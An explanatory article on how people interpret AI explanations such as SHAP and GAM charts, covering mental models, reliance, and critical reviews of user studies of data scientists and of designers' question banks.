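# How users interpret AI explanations: the part played by goals, mental models and the interface

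## What is an AI explanation, and what must a reader supply to understand it?

An AI explanation is information shown to a person to account for an AI system's output, or for how the system behaves in general. It can be a chart, a highlighted patch of an X-ray, a similar past case or a paragraph of text. People want explanations because a machine-learning model learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, as older software did, and often has so many interacting parts that even its developers cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to recover the reasons. It goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s and grew quickly once deep neural networks spread.

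Most work on AI explanations has focused on algorithms. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) objected that much of this work relied on researchers' own intuition about what makes a good explanation, and they asked product designers what users wanted to know. In the same year, Kaur and colleagues watched data scientists misread charts from explanation tools. How a person interprets an explanation depends partly on what they are trying to do, what they already believe about the system, and how the screen presents the explanation.

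### The main forms of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as a model's prediction that a certain person has a high income. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall, such as which facts about people most affect its predictions. Many techniques can provide both kinds, because an analyst can collect thousands of local explanations and summarise them.

A model's inputs are called features. If the model makes predictions about people, its features might include age, schooling and weekly hours of work. Feature attribution gives each feature a score for its contribution to an output. LIME, a well-known method, fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for inputs close to a single case, then uses the simple model's coefficients as the scores. A saliency map does the same for a picture or a text by shading the pixels or words that contributed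 most.

A generalized additive model, or GAM, needs no separate method to explain it. The model sums one function per feature, and anyone can plot each function as a curve. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a Microsoft software package, shows such a curve for age, with the predicted probability rising between ages 20 and 50. The whole curve is a global explanation. The curve's height at one person's age, together with the heights of the other features' curves at that person's values, is a local explanation.

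Some other forms don't use scores. An explanation by example presents similar cases that received the same output, or nearly identical cases that received a different one. A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had $5,000 less debt. Rules state conditions in if-then form. A confidence score is the system's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right, but it gives no reason for the output. A language model can also explain its own answer or another model's scores in ordinary prose.

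### A worked example: one prediction in SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a method and Python package that divides a prediction among the input features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. SHAP begins from a baseline, the model's average output over some reference group, and adds one score per feature until it reaches the output for this person:

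f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the model's output for person x, φ₀ is the baseline, and the other φ values are the scores of the n features. In the example, the sum is −1.1 + 0.9 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.3.

| Step | Score | Running total (log-odds) | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −1.1 | 25% |
| Education | +0.9 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Age | +0.7 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Hours worked | −0.2 | 0.3 | 57% |

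The chart's unit is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not, so a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, or log-odds of about −1.1. Log-odds of zero mean 50%. Many models add up evidence on this scale and convert to a probability only at the end. Adding a score of 0.9 always multiplies the odds by about 2.5, but its effect in percentage points depends on the starting probability. It lifts this person from 25% to 45%, but would lift someone already at 88% only to 95%. A reader misreads the chart by taking 0.9 to mean "90%", or by treating the 20-point rise as fixed. If age were stacked first, education's bar would run from 40% to 62%.

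Where does the 0.9 come from? SHAP borrows a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides the winnings of a team among its players:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. In effect, SHAP reveals the person's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. The order matters when features overlap or interact. Education might add 1.1 if it comes first, 0.9 in the middle and 0.7 if it comes last, because age and hours have already provided part of the same information. Three features allow six orders, and SHAP averages over all six to give education a score of 0.9. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing the output among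 the features meets three conditions: the scores sum to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

These scores describe the model's arithmetic precisely, but readers can easily mistake them for causes. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues demonstrate the problem in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation. They simulated 10,000 subscribers to a product, so that they knew every true effect in advance, then trained a model to predict who would renew and ran SHAP on it. Customers who reported more bugs received higher predictions of renewal, although in the simulation reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and encountering one made it less likely. The pattern arose because customers who need the product use it more, so they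 encounter and report more bugs but still renew. The scores described the model correctly, but a manager who treated them as causal and released more bugs would have reduced renewals. Similarly, +0.9 for education is not evidence that another degree would raise this person's pay.

A reader also cannot tell from the scores whether the data were sound. An example in the SHAP documentation uses a standard dataset on whether people made over $50,000 in the 1990s. Someone who saw the resulting chart today without knowing the date of the data could not tell that the threshold was about thirty years old. The scores also add up in the same way when the prediction is wrong, so the bars would look the same if the person actually earned $20,000.

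### From the model to the reader

*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a conceptual paper without user data, traces an explanation from data, model and output to an analyst who selects findings, then through an interface to a recipient who must interpret them afresh. Information can be lost or added at each stage.

The scores depend on the method as well as the model. If education matters a great deal for older workers and hardly at all for young ones, a single score blends the two effects. The method also compares the person with a reference group, which the model does not do. If that group contained only university graduates, the baseline in the example might be −0.2 and education's score close to zero, but the final prediction would still be 57%. The analyst must also decide what it means for a feature to be unknown. An analyst can fill the gap with values from anyone in the reference group, which may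 produce a nineteen-year-old with a doctorate, or only with values that fit the rest of the person's record. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two options give the same Shapley values only when the features are independent, so the uniqueness that Lundberg and Lee proved holds only after the analyst has chosen between them.

Different methods make different choices of this kind, and their results differ. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that authors should report theirs alongside the scores. That seems right, but the advice is for people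 who publish explanations, and someone looking at a finished chart usually cannot recover the assumptions behind it.

A designer then turns the scores into a display by rounding them, sorting and colouring the bars, and perhaps grouping small ones under "other". The designer may also leave out the baseline or the unit. The label "education" might mean years in school, a certificate or an arbitrary code number.

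The reader then has to translate what is on the screen into terms that matter for the task. In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) called this distance between a system's state and a person's goals the Gulf of Evaluation. His refrigerator had one control marked "freezer" and another marked "fresh food", but the two interacted, so neither adjusted its compartment independently. He suspected that one set the only thermostat while the other divided the cold air between the compartments. Readers may make a similar mistake with a bar marked "education" if they assume that changing education would change the outcome.

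### Mental models and conceptual models

Everyone who reads such a chart already has some idea of what the machine is doing. This idea is a mental model, a person's own beliefs about how a system works, which they use to predict and interpret what it does. Norman's 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models* distinguishes it from a conceptual model, which teachers, designers, scientists or engineers devise to understand or teach the system, and which is meant to be accurate, consistent and complete. For an AI product, the conceptual model is usually the designer's own account of the system and its use. Norman observed that the two models should correspond but too often do not.

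For the income chart, C(t) contains a baseline, a log-odds scale and an average over orders. M(t) might be the belief that the computer awards points for merit, as an employer would. Someone who believes this will read +0.9 as credit for a degree and −0.2 as a fault to correct, and nothing on the chart will show that they are wrong.

Norman drew partly on informal observation of reasonably experienced users of pocket calculators, who thought aloud as they did sums. They pressed the clear button several times before a new problem, even on calculators that did not need clearing. This was technically unnecessary but sensible as a habit, because one rule covered every calculator and they did not have to remember which ones needed clearing. He concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people mix up similar devices, and that they have only a limited ability to "run" a model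 in their heads to work out what a system will do. A mental model has to be useful to its owner, but it does not have to be accurate.

A designer cannot correct these beliefs directly. The Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models* describes Norman's later account, from 1988, in which the designer reaches the user only through the "system image", the system as the user encounters it, which the user must interpret like a text. An explanation is part of the system image. It can correct a mistaken mental model, but the reader will rely partly on that model to interpret the explanation.

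Researchers have applied the idea to present-day AI, but they do not agree on how to measure mental models. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, note that researchers use interviews, drawings and prediction tests, each with its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes their results hard to compare. The proposal also gives an example of how a false belief can do harm. Programmers keep a list of files that their version-control software should ignore, often because the files are private. A user who wrongly assumes that an AI coding agent cannot read those files may send passwords to an outside company.

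### Faithfulness, trust and reliance

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. A GAM's curves are faithful because the model computes its answer by adding them up. LIME's simple model is faithful only to the extent that it imitates the original model near the case being explained. Prose from a language model is not guaranteed to be faithful. Zhong points out that fluent wording does not establish faithfulness, which needs separate tests of whether the text tracks the model's behaviour. Faithfulness also does not depend on whether readers understand or believe the explanation.

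Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance describes whether the person follows or rejects the system's output. A person's reliance may not match their trust. For example, a tired clerk who thinks little of the software may accept its suggestion to save time.

Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, a person who always follows it relies appropriately in 80 cases and over-relies in 20, without judging any of them. An explanation that only makes people more willing to agree with the system will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, so a study that reports only how often people followed the system does not show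 that the explanation helped them.

### Three readers of one chart

Suppose a lender uses the income model in its loan decisions and wants a probability of at least 60% that an applicant earns over $50,000. The model gives the person in the example a probability of 57%, which is below that threshold.

A developer looking for a bug needs to look beyond one applicant. She wants to know why hours worked count against someone with a full-time job, whether this happens in thousands of other records, and whether blank fields were recorded as zero hours. The chart may make her suspect a bug, but she has to check the data and global explanations to find out whether there is one.

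The loan officer has to decide today whether to follow the model in this case. The bars help if they reveal something the officer can check, such as that the model has no feature for the job the applicant started last month. Knowing how often the model is right about people who score near 57% would probably help more, but the chart doesn't include that figure.

The refused applicant wants to know what would have led to approval. The bar for hours shows −0.2, which is a comparison with a reference group. Without it, the total would be 0.5, or 62%, enough for approval. But the bar does not show how many hours would bring the hours score up to zero, and a change in hours could also shift the scores for age and education. A counterfactual explanation would give the number of hours needed for approval. To find out whether the lender has the wrong hours on file, the applicant needs to see the file.

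## What happens when data scientists use interpretability tools?

The developer in the lending example could suspect a problem from a chart, but had to check the data to confirm it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether professional data scientists form such suspicions and check them. An interpretability tool is software that produces explanations of a model, mainly for the people who build it. The researchers chose the SHAP package and InterpretML's version of GAMs because both were free, widely used and able to give local and global explanations. They held six interviews about what usually goes wrong in machine-learning work, then watched 11 data scientists explore a dataset with faults in it, and then surveyed 197.

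### A dataset with faults in it

The six interviewees were data scientists at a large technology company. Five of the problems they described concerned data, and the sixth was the difficulty of improving a model by looking at only a few of its mistakes. The researchers built all six problems into a task on the Adult Income dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census and records whether each person made more than $50,000.

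| Problem | What participants faced | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age 38 written over the real age of 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal workers split among "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded twice, under two names | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours cut into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
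| Changes over time | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to debug | A request to improve the model using 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

The age fault imitates the common shortcut of filling in missing values with the average, which for age was 38 in this data. Doing this only for high earners creates a false pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the records include 250 people who really are 38, of whom 80, or 32%, are high earners. If the researchers change the age of another 240 high earners to 38, the records show 320 high earners out of 490, or 65%. The age curve of a model trained on these records has a spike at 38. The spike describes the model correctly, so a data scientist can find the fault only by asking why a 38-year-old should earn so much more than someone of 37 or 39.

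The duplicate education feature is harder to see because it makes a bar shorter. The two versions carry the same information, so its importance is split between them, and education looks less important than it is.

### What 11 data scientists noticed

Kaur and colleagues used a contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch someone do a realistic task and talk to them about it. Each participant received a notebook (a document that mixes text with runnable code) containing the data, a trained model and one interpretability tool. Six people used GAMs and five used SHAP. All had experience with machine learning, and on average they rated themselves moderately familiar with their tool. They also had a printed tutorial that explained the charts and covered the mathematics lightly.

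The participants then answered ten questions, six of which touched on the problems in the table. The scoring was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem, as did a remark that the model needed more testing. Even so, Kaur and colleagues report that participants identified only 2.5 of the six problems on average. They rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

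Results varied widely between the problems, which the average doesn't show. Most participants answered well when the problem was raised in the question, as in the one about using 1994 data today. The first four rows of the table are data faults that participants had to notice for themselves, and they did so 11 times out of a possible 44.

The wording of the questions probably explains some of this. One question asked how age was related to income, and participants could answer it by reporting a peak at 38 without considering whether the peak was believable. But the task was realistic in that respect, because people who build models at work aren't warned that there is a fault to find either.

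### Misuse, disuse and popular tools

Kaur and colleagues used two terms from automation research to describe what they saw. Misuse is relying on a tool too heavily, and disuse is neglecting it. These correspond to over-reliance and under-reliance, but on the explanation tool rather than on the model's predictions.

Most participants misused the tools. One GAM user saw that age 38 had the strongest positive influence on income, admitted not knowing why, and decided that it made sense. A SHAP user was more careful and ran separate statistical tests on the data. When a comparison of average ages agreed with SHAP, this participant concluded "All's good!" and gave the highest confidence ratings. But the comparison and the SHAP chart both used the same altered ages, so their agreement could not have revealed the problem.

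Two participants were more skeptical. One complained that the GAM tool produced pictures without interpreting them. The other could not work out how SHAP calculated its scores, began to doubt that it offered much beyond what anyone could infer unaided, and gave up on it. This participant also noticed that the charts used different axis ranges, so bars of equal length could stand for unequal scores. Many of those who trusted the tool missed this and misjudged how much each feature had contributed.

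Several people trusted the tools because other people used them. One SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed that the developers of such a popular package had a reason for showing them. Popularity is a sensible reason to choose a tool, but it doesn't show that a particular result is correct, because even a popular package will produce a spike at 38 if someone gives it the wrong ages.

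A later master's thesis carried out at the bank ING, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), partly supports these findings. It followed the same design, with four interviews and ten further participants, but replaced the census data with credit records, partly because both tools' documentation uses the Adult Income census data and participants might recognise it. All four interviewees had had trouble understanding the output of such tools. In the main task, unclear charts led people to fall back on intuition, as in the earlier study, but also made them suspicious of the explanations, the data and the model. Confusion therefore does not always lead to trust, but with ten participants in this study and 11 in the earlier one, the samples are too small to estimate how often it does.

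### A survey with nonsense charts

Kaur and colleagues used the survey to test whether people respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence. They recruited through company mailing lists and social media, accepted people who rated their machine-learning experience at least 3 out of 7, and kept 197 of 253 responses after removing those with gibberish or copied text. The data, models and tools were the same as before, but respondents saw ready-made results and could not explore the data themselves.

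Chance decided which of four groups each person joined:

| | Normal charts | Manipulated charts |
|---|---|---|
| GAM | 49 people | 51 people |
| SHAP | 51 people | 46 people |

In the manipulated groups, the researchers rearranged the feature names on the global and local explanations so that the least important features appeared most important. The bars kept their lengths but had the wrong labels. A respondent might see a trivial fact about a person at the top of the chart and something as relevant as education near the bottom.

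The one clear effect of the manipulation was that people who saw the nonsense charts were less confident that the underlying model was reasonable. This happened with both tools, but among people who saw these charts, GAM users were more sceptical of the model than users of the other tool. So respondents paid some attention to what the charts contained.

The researchers found no difference between the groups in people's confidence that the explanations were reasonable, or in how ready they thought the model was for deployment (real-world use). Few respondents in any group wrote down a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. About two-thirds rated the model's readiness favourably, 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% rated it low.

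The data scientists' steady confidence in the explanations may have been reasonable. If a chart indicates that a model depends on trivial features, a reader can reasonably conclude that the chart is right and the model is bad. The fall in confidence in the model is consistent with this. The deployment ratings are harder to defend. All four groups judged models trained on the altered data, so a low rating was justified even with the correct charts.

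The written answers suggest why so many people were willing to go ahead. Some relied mainly on the performance figures, which the manipulation had not changed, and on their experience with similar numbers. Others invented explanations to fit the chart. One respondent, looking at a manipulated SHAP chart, found it natural that a married, college-educated person with a full-time job would have a high income. That belief is plausible, but it was not evidence that the model used those facts as the chart suggested. Another respondent, who saw normal charts, approved of the model's higher predictions for widowed people because they were more likely to inherit, even though the dataset's question was about income rather than inherited wealth.

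### Who could say what the score meant?

Every chart in the survey had an axis labelled "Score" or "SHAP value", and respondents had to describe in their own words what it represented. For a local explanation, a good answer is how much a feature raised or lowered the person's prediction. The middle column of the table below covers charts of a single feature. These are either the GAM's curve or SHAP's dependence plot, in which each dot shows one person's value for the feature and the score given to that value.

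According to *Summarize with Caution* (2022), both packages calculate a feature's global score by averaging the size of its scores for everyone in the training data, ignoring whether each score is positive or negative. If education adds 0.9 for half the people and subtracts 0.9 for the other half, its global score is 0.9, although the plain average is zero. A long bar shows that the feature moves predictions a lot, but not in which direction.

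| Description of the score axis | Local explanation | Single-feature chart | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Did not understand it | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

Answers to a free-text question in a survey of about 44 minutes probably understate what people know. Someone who typed "SHAP value" may have understood more but wanted to finish the survey. People can also use a bar chart without knowing its unit, since anyone can see which bar is longest. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they found it hard to separate a general grasp of the charts from a deeper understanding of the scores.

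The bottom row is more worrying because it includes definite errors. These respondents often mistook the score for the model's prediction or for the person's actual income category in the data. Anyone who makes either mistake will misread every bar on the chart.

Many respondents also expected too much of the tools. Some said they would use the charts at work for automatic checks for social bias in the data or for unfair outcomes, which no interpretability tool could then provide. Kaur and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the users' mental models and the designers' conceptual model. The designers meant the tools to help users inspect a model themselves, but many users believed the tools had already done this for them.

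### How strong is the 2020 evidence?

GAM users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users, felt more confident in their understanding and reported less mental effort. Kaur and colleagues take this as a sign that GAM explanations are easier to understand. The comparison cannot establish this, because the two groups saw different models. Running SHAP on the GAM would have taken too much computing, so the researchers applied it to LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. The two models were about equally accurate, at 90.7% and 90.4%, but LightGBM can let the effect of one feature depend on another. The SHAP charts may have been harder to read because they were poorly designed or because LightGBM's behavior was more complex to show.

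A smaller concern is that the researchers planned 40 comparisons, five for each of eight outcomes, and did not correct for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of the 40 would look significant by chance even if nothing had any effect. The fall in confidence in the model is much too strong to be due to chance and would remain significant after the strictest standard correction. The differences between GAM and SHAP appeared on three outcomes, with both normal and manipulated charts, so chance is unlikely to account for all of them.

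The findings of no difference call for more caution because, with about 50 people in each group, a comparison between two groups will often miss effects smaller than half a standard deviation. The nonsense charts may have made people slightly less willing to deploy the model without the survey detecting it, so the most we can conclude is that the charts had no large effect on willingness to deploy.

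Some of the published figures also don't fit a sample of 197. The main test of confidence in the model has 101 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size, but four groups totalling 197 people would normally give 193. The reported 1.9% would also be 3.7 people out of 197, which isn't a whole number. Some analyses therefore seem to include fewer than 197 respondents. This hardly affects the conclusion about the axes, since a handful of correct answers would be a poor result even in a group half that size.

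The researchers overstate one finding about experience. They describe a strong correlation between more experience and lower confidence in the explanations, but its value is −0.17, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Squaring that value shows that experience accounts for about 3% of the variation in confidence. For confidence in the model, the correlation is −0.27, or about 7% of the variation. More experienced people were slightly more sceptical on average, but the length of time someone had worked in machine learning would barely help predict how sceptical they were.

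The largest gap in the study's design is the lack of a control group working without a tool. The 11 participants might have missed just as many faults, or more, with only the raw data. The 2020 results show that the tools did not protect people from mistakes, but not whether they made things worse.

### Did the tools make things worse?

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) ran that experiment with 119 people who worked in machine learning. They started from bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited time, attention and information, and so usually "satisfice", or settle for an answer that seems good enough. A diner who orders the most popular dish without reading the whole menu is satisficing, and it generally works. The researchers suspected that a ready-made chart gives people a good-enough answer so quickly that they stop looking.

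The study again used the Adult Income data, with the age fault and the duplicated education feature. Participants worked in an online notebook and answered five multiple-choice questions. The control group had an ordinary model without built-in explanations. Two groups had static charts, one from GAMs and the other from SHAP. Two more had interactive dashboards, either Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard, built on a GAM, or Google's What-If Tool, which used SHAP and LightGBM. Both dashboards let participants filter data, edit a person's details and see how the prediction changed.

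One question was a simulation test, in which participants predicted the model's output for one individual. They saw the individual's features and, except in the control group, a local explanation with the prediction cut off. The right answer was that the model would predict an income above $50,000, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. One wrong option was based on the large negative bar for the baseline, which was easy to spot on the chart. Another was that the individual had a low income because they had never married, which relied on a stereotype.

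| Group | People | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59.2% |
| GAM charts | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44.2% |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42.4% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 40.9% |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 41.7% |

The control group scored 15 to 18 percentage points higher than each of the other groups, which is a little less than one extra correct answer per person on the five-question test. Kaur and colleagues had preregistered their hypotheses, and the differences in accuracy were statistically significant. Dashboard users found the task harder than people with static charts did and scored no better, although the researchers had expected the dashboards to encourage more careful thinking. Several dashboard users complained about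 the number of controls, and one described the What-If Tool as "extremely burdensome to navigate".

The four groups with tools scored between 41% and 44%, only slightly above the 40% expected from guessing, since two of the five options for each question counted as correct. The researchers took tool users' frequent choice of plausible but wrong answers as evidence of satisficing, but three of the five options were in the plausible category. Random choices would be 20% fully accurate, 60% plausible and 20% simply inaccurate, compared with 26%, 55% and 19% for the SHAP group.

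These results don't prove that people were guessing, because the wrong options were meant to be tempting, and someone who glanced at the chart and reasoned badly could easily score near 40%. The GAM group also chose the simply inaccurate option only 10% of the time, half the rate expected from guessing. Still, the totals alone can't show whether people were satisficing or just clicking through the survey to get the $25 gift card.

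Another problem with the control group is that its members could get explanations, but had to work for them. The researchers supplied some code and links so that people would not give up, and the hint for the simulation question contained the same local explanation that the other groups saw immediately. Control participants used about three of their five hints, read more documentation and wrote more code of their own. Part of the fivefold difference in time therefore came from the design of the task. If less committed people dropped out of the harder version, those who stayed would also have been better than average. The published group sizes can't show whether this happened, because they cover only the responses that the researchers kept.

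The experiment is good evidence that people given a ready-made chart can end up with a worse understanding than people who have to investigate for themselves. It is weaker evidence that the charts themselves caused the difference, because the groups also differed in how much work they had to do. Adding a group that wrote its own code and then received the charts would help separate the effect of the charts from the effect of the work.

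### Does expertise help?

In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer, and those for whom it was a larger part of their daily work, read the charts more accurately. Together with familiarity and time in their current role, these factors explained about 27% of the variation in accuracy, which is considerable for a survey of this kind. More experienced respondents also gave the model lower deployment ratings. The analysis was exploratory and needed confirmation, and some respondents did not fit the pattern. One person with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no red flags in a manipulated chart.

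In the 2024 experiment, neither general experience of machine learning nor experience with interpretability tools predicted whether people would satisfice. People who had spent more hours with such tools were less likely to choose the wrong answer that stood out on the chart, but experience explained only about 9% of the variation in those choices.

The two studies also found opposite relationships between confidence and accuracy. In the 2020 survey, people who felt they understood the charts tended to read them correctly (correlation 0.49). In the 2024 experiment, people who were more confident in their answers tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.25). The questions may explain part of this difference. The survey asked people to read facts off a chart, such as which feature ranked third, while the experiment asked for judgements and offered tempting mistakes. The 2024 control group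 was also more accurate and less confident than the other groups. Pooling all the groups can produce a negative correlation for that reason alone, even if confident people within each group did no worse.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists. Participants used SHAP to explore records of Titanic passengers while thinking aloud, then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the model and its explanations. Sessions, including interviews and a SHAP tutorial, averaged a little over an hour, with about a third of that time spent on the SHAP charts. Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 74.2% for experts. Both groups were very confident, at about 6 out of 7.

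Novices studied the SHAP charts closely, returned to them before answering and treated them as the truth about the model. One recalled an earlier chart as showing that men were more likely to survive the Titanic, and thought a new case agreed with it. In fact, women survived at a far higher rate, and another novice read this correctly from the charts. Experts started with a hypothesis about the data, skimmed one chart of each kind and often wrote their own code to check a point.

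The experts' caution was sometimes justified. One wanted to know whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was the slope of a line. It is not, and treating it as one would lead to wrong predictions about what happens when the feature changes. But several experts blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and saw this as a reason to ignore it. Only two recognised that SHAP had helped to expose these problems. Experts therefore tended towards what the 2020 study called disuse, while novices were more inclined to misuse the tool.

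Naqvi and colleagues attribute the novices' higher score to their more thorough reading of the charts. They may be right, but the difference could also be due to chance. The gap is 6.7 points, or two-thirds of one question, and the researchers report no significance test. Scores varied so much within each group that the gap's standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance from one sample to another, is about 7 points. The data are compatible with anything from novices scoring about 20 points higher to experts scoring about 8 points higher.

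The studies also defined expertise differently. The 2020 and 2024 studies used self-reported experience. Naqvi and colleagues used a test of AI knowledge, on which experts scored at least 67%, and checked the result in an interview. They chose that cutoff partly to get groups of similar size that performed differently on the task, which makes the split hard to use for testing whether expertise affects performance. All 23 participants were between 21 and 30, and 21 of them had graduate degrees. The study therefore compares young professionals and students with more and less knowledge of AI, and doesn't include anyone with 20 years of job experience.

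The researchers first advertised on public forums and LinkedIn, which brought 400 people with high scores on the knowledge test. In interviews, most turned out to know much less than their scores suggested, and they were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded this round and recruited through universities, industry groups and personal contacts instead. The earlier studies may have had a similar problem, because the 2020 survey and the 2024 experiment both advertised on social media and did not interview their respondents. The 2024 questionnaire refers to 2022 as the present, so its respondents are less likely to have used chatbots, but some may not have been practitioners, which would help explain why scores were so close to guessing.

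The three results on expertise conflict less than they first appear to. Experience seems to help people read a chart correctly. The study with the largest sample found a clear relationship, and the two smaller studies measured something else. None of the studies shows that experience reliably leads people to question what they have read, and the experts in the Titanic study who did so often questioned the wrong thing. It is still unclear whether novices answer such questions better than experts. Researchers would need about 100 people in each group to reliably detect a gap of 6.7 points.

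## What do people want an explanation for?

The data scientists in these experiments answered questions that researchers had written. Outside a study, people have their own questions, and a chart that doesn't address those questions won't help them, even if they read it correctly.

In 2020, Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM to find out what those questions are. Their interviewees' work includes learning what users need and agreeing with engineers on what a product can offer. The products included a clinical decision-support system, a supply-chain tool, a medical imaging system and chatbots, and almost every designer worked on a different one. Only 37.5% of the products explained individual decisions at the time, so the designers were often describing a need that their product did not yet meet.

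### A bank of questions

Liao and colleagues treated an explanation as the answer to a question. They listed the kinds of explanation that existing algorithms could produce, then identified the question each kind answered. They took four categories of question (how, why, why not and what if) from earlier work by Lim and Dey, and derived two more, "how to be that" and "how to still be this", from the algorithms. They then added questions about input, output and performance, which a developer can answer by describing the system, without an explanation algorithm.

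The table gives one question from each category. An "instance" is a single case, such as one loan applicant. The answers in the first three rows follow *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), a later paper that built a design method on the question bank.

| Category | Sample question | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What kind of data does the system learn from? | A description of the training data |
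| Output | What kind of output does the system give? | A description of the system's functions and their scope |
| Performance | How often does the system make mistakes? | Accuracy figures, or the system's uncertainty about each output |
| How | How does the system make predictions? | Global feature attribution, or a decision tree or set of rules that approximates the model |
| Why | Why is this instance given this prediction? | Local feature attribution, or similar cases with the same output |
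| Why not | Why is this instance predicted P instead of Q? | A counterfactual explanation, or a nearly identical case with a different output |
| What if | What would the system predict if this instance changes to…? | A plot of how the prediction changes with one feature |
| How to be that | How should this instance change to get a different prediction? | A counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | What is the scope of change permitted to still get the same prediction? | A rule that guarantees the output for every case that fits it |

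The last three categories are easy to confuse. Suppose the lender requires a probability of at least 60%. If an applicant asks "what if I worked 45 hours a week?", she wants to know how that change would affect her probability. If she has 57% and asks how to reach 60%, she wants to know what to change. If she already has 62% and plans to cut her hours, she needs the last category, because she wants to know how far she can cut them before she loses the loan.

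A counterfactual explanation can answer both "why not" and "how to be that" questions, but the same explanation doesn't always answer both. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), people ask "why not" when a prediction surprises them and "how to be that" when they want to change it. "The bank would have approved you if you were ten years younger" is a reasonable answer to "why not", but it doesn't help applicants get approved because they can't change their age.

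### 170 questions from 20 interviews

In a typical interview, the designer picked one product and listed the questions its users might ask before seeing the researchers' six cards. One card combined the categories "why" and "why not", and another combined the three categories about changing a case. The designer then said whether users asked such questions. The designer could also add a category on a blank card and, if there was time, sorted the cards by priority.

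The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted one of the nine categories. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the other 46, such as a request for an article's summary, because they made sense only for a particular product. The remaining 24 yielded five new types of question. Users wanted to know how the system would change over time, how to improve it, why it used or ignored certain data, what its technical terms meant, and how things had turned out for other people who used it.

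Explanation algorithms can answer less than 73% of users' questions, because the 124 out of 170 behind that figure include questions about data, output and performance. A question can also fit a category and still get a poor answer. One designer, who worked on a tool that predicted clothing sales, had tried LIME. LIME could indicate that a garment would sell badly because it was boot cut, but the designer wanted to know whether a skinny cut would sell better.

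The "why" card often ranked near the top, and users asked "why" questions about every product, mostly after something unexpected happened. The performance card repeatedly came last, especially for users without a background in AI and for less critical decisions. The counterfactual card did not rank high either, and only three of the 170 questions were of that type. Liao and colleagues describe the ranking in words without giving tallies, so small differences in rank don't mean much.

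Performance ranked low even though anyone deciding whether to follow a system should care how often it is right. The designers objected mainly to the usual figures. They thought that lay users would struggle to interpret an accuracy score, that accuracy on test data might not match what users experienced, and that a small improvement would make no difference to someone who had to check the output anyway. Users did want to know whether the system was good enough for a given purpose and what kinds of mistakes it made.

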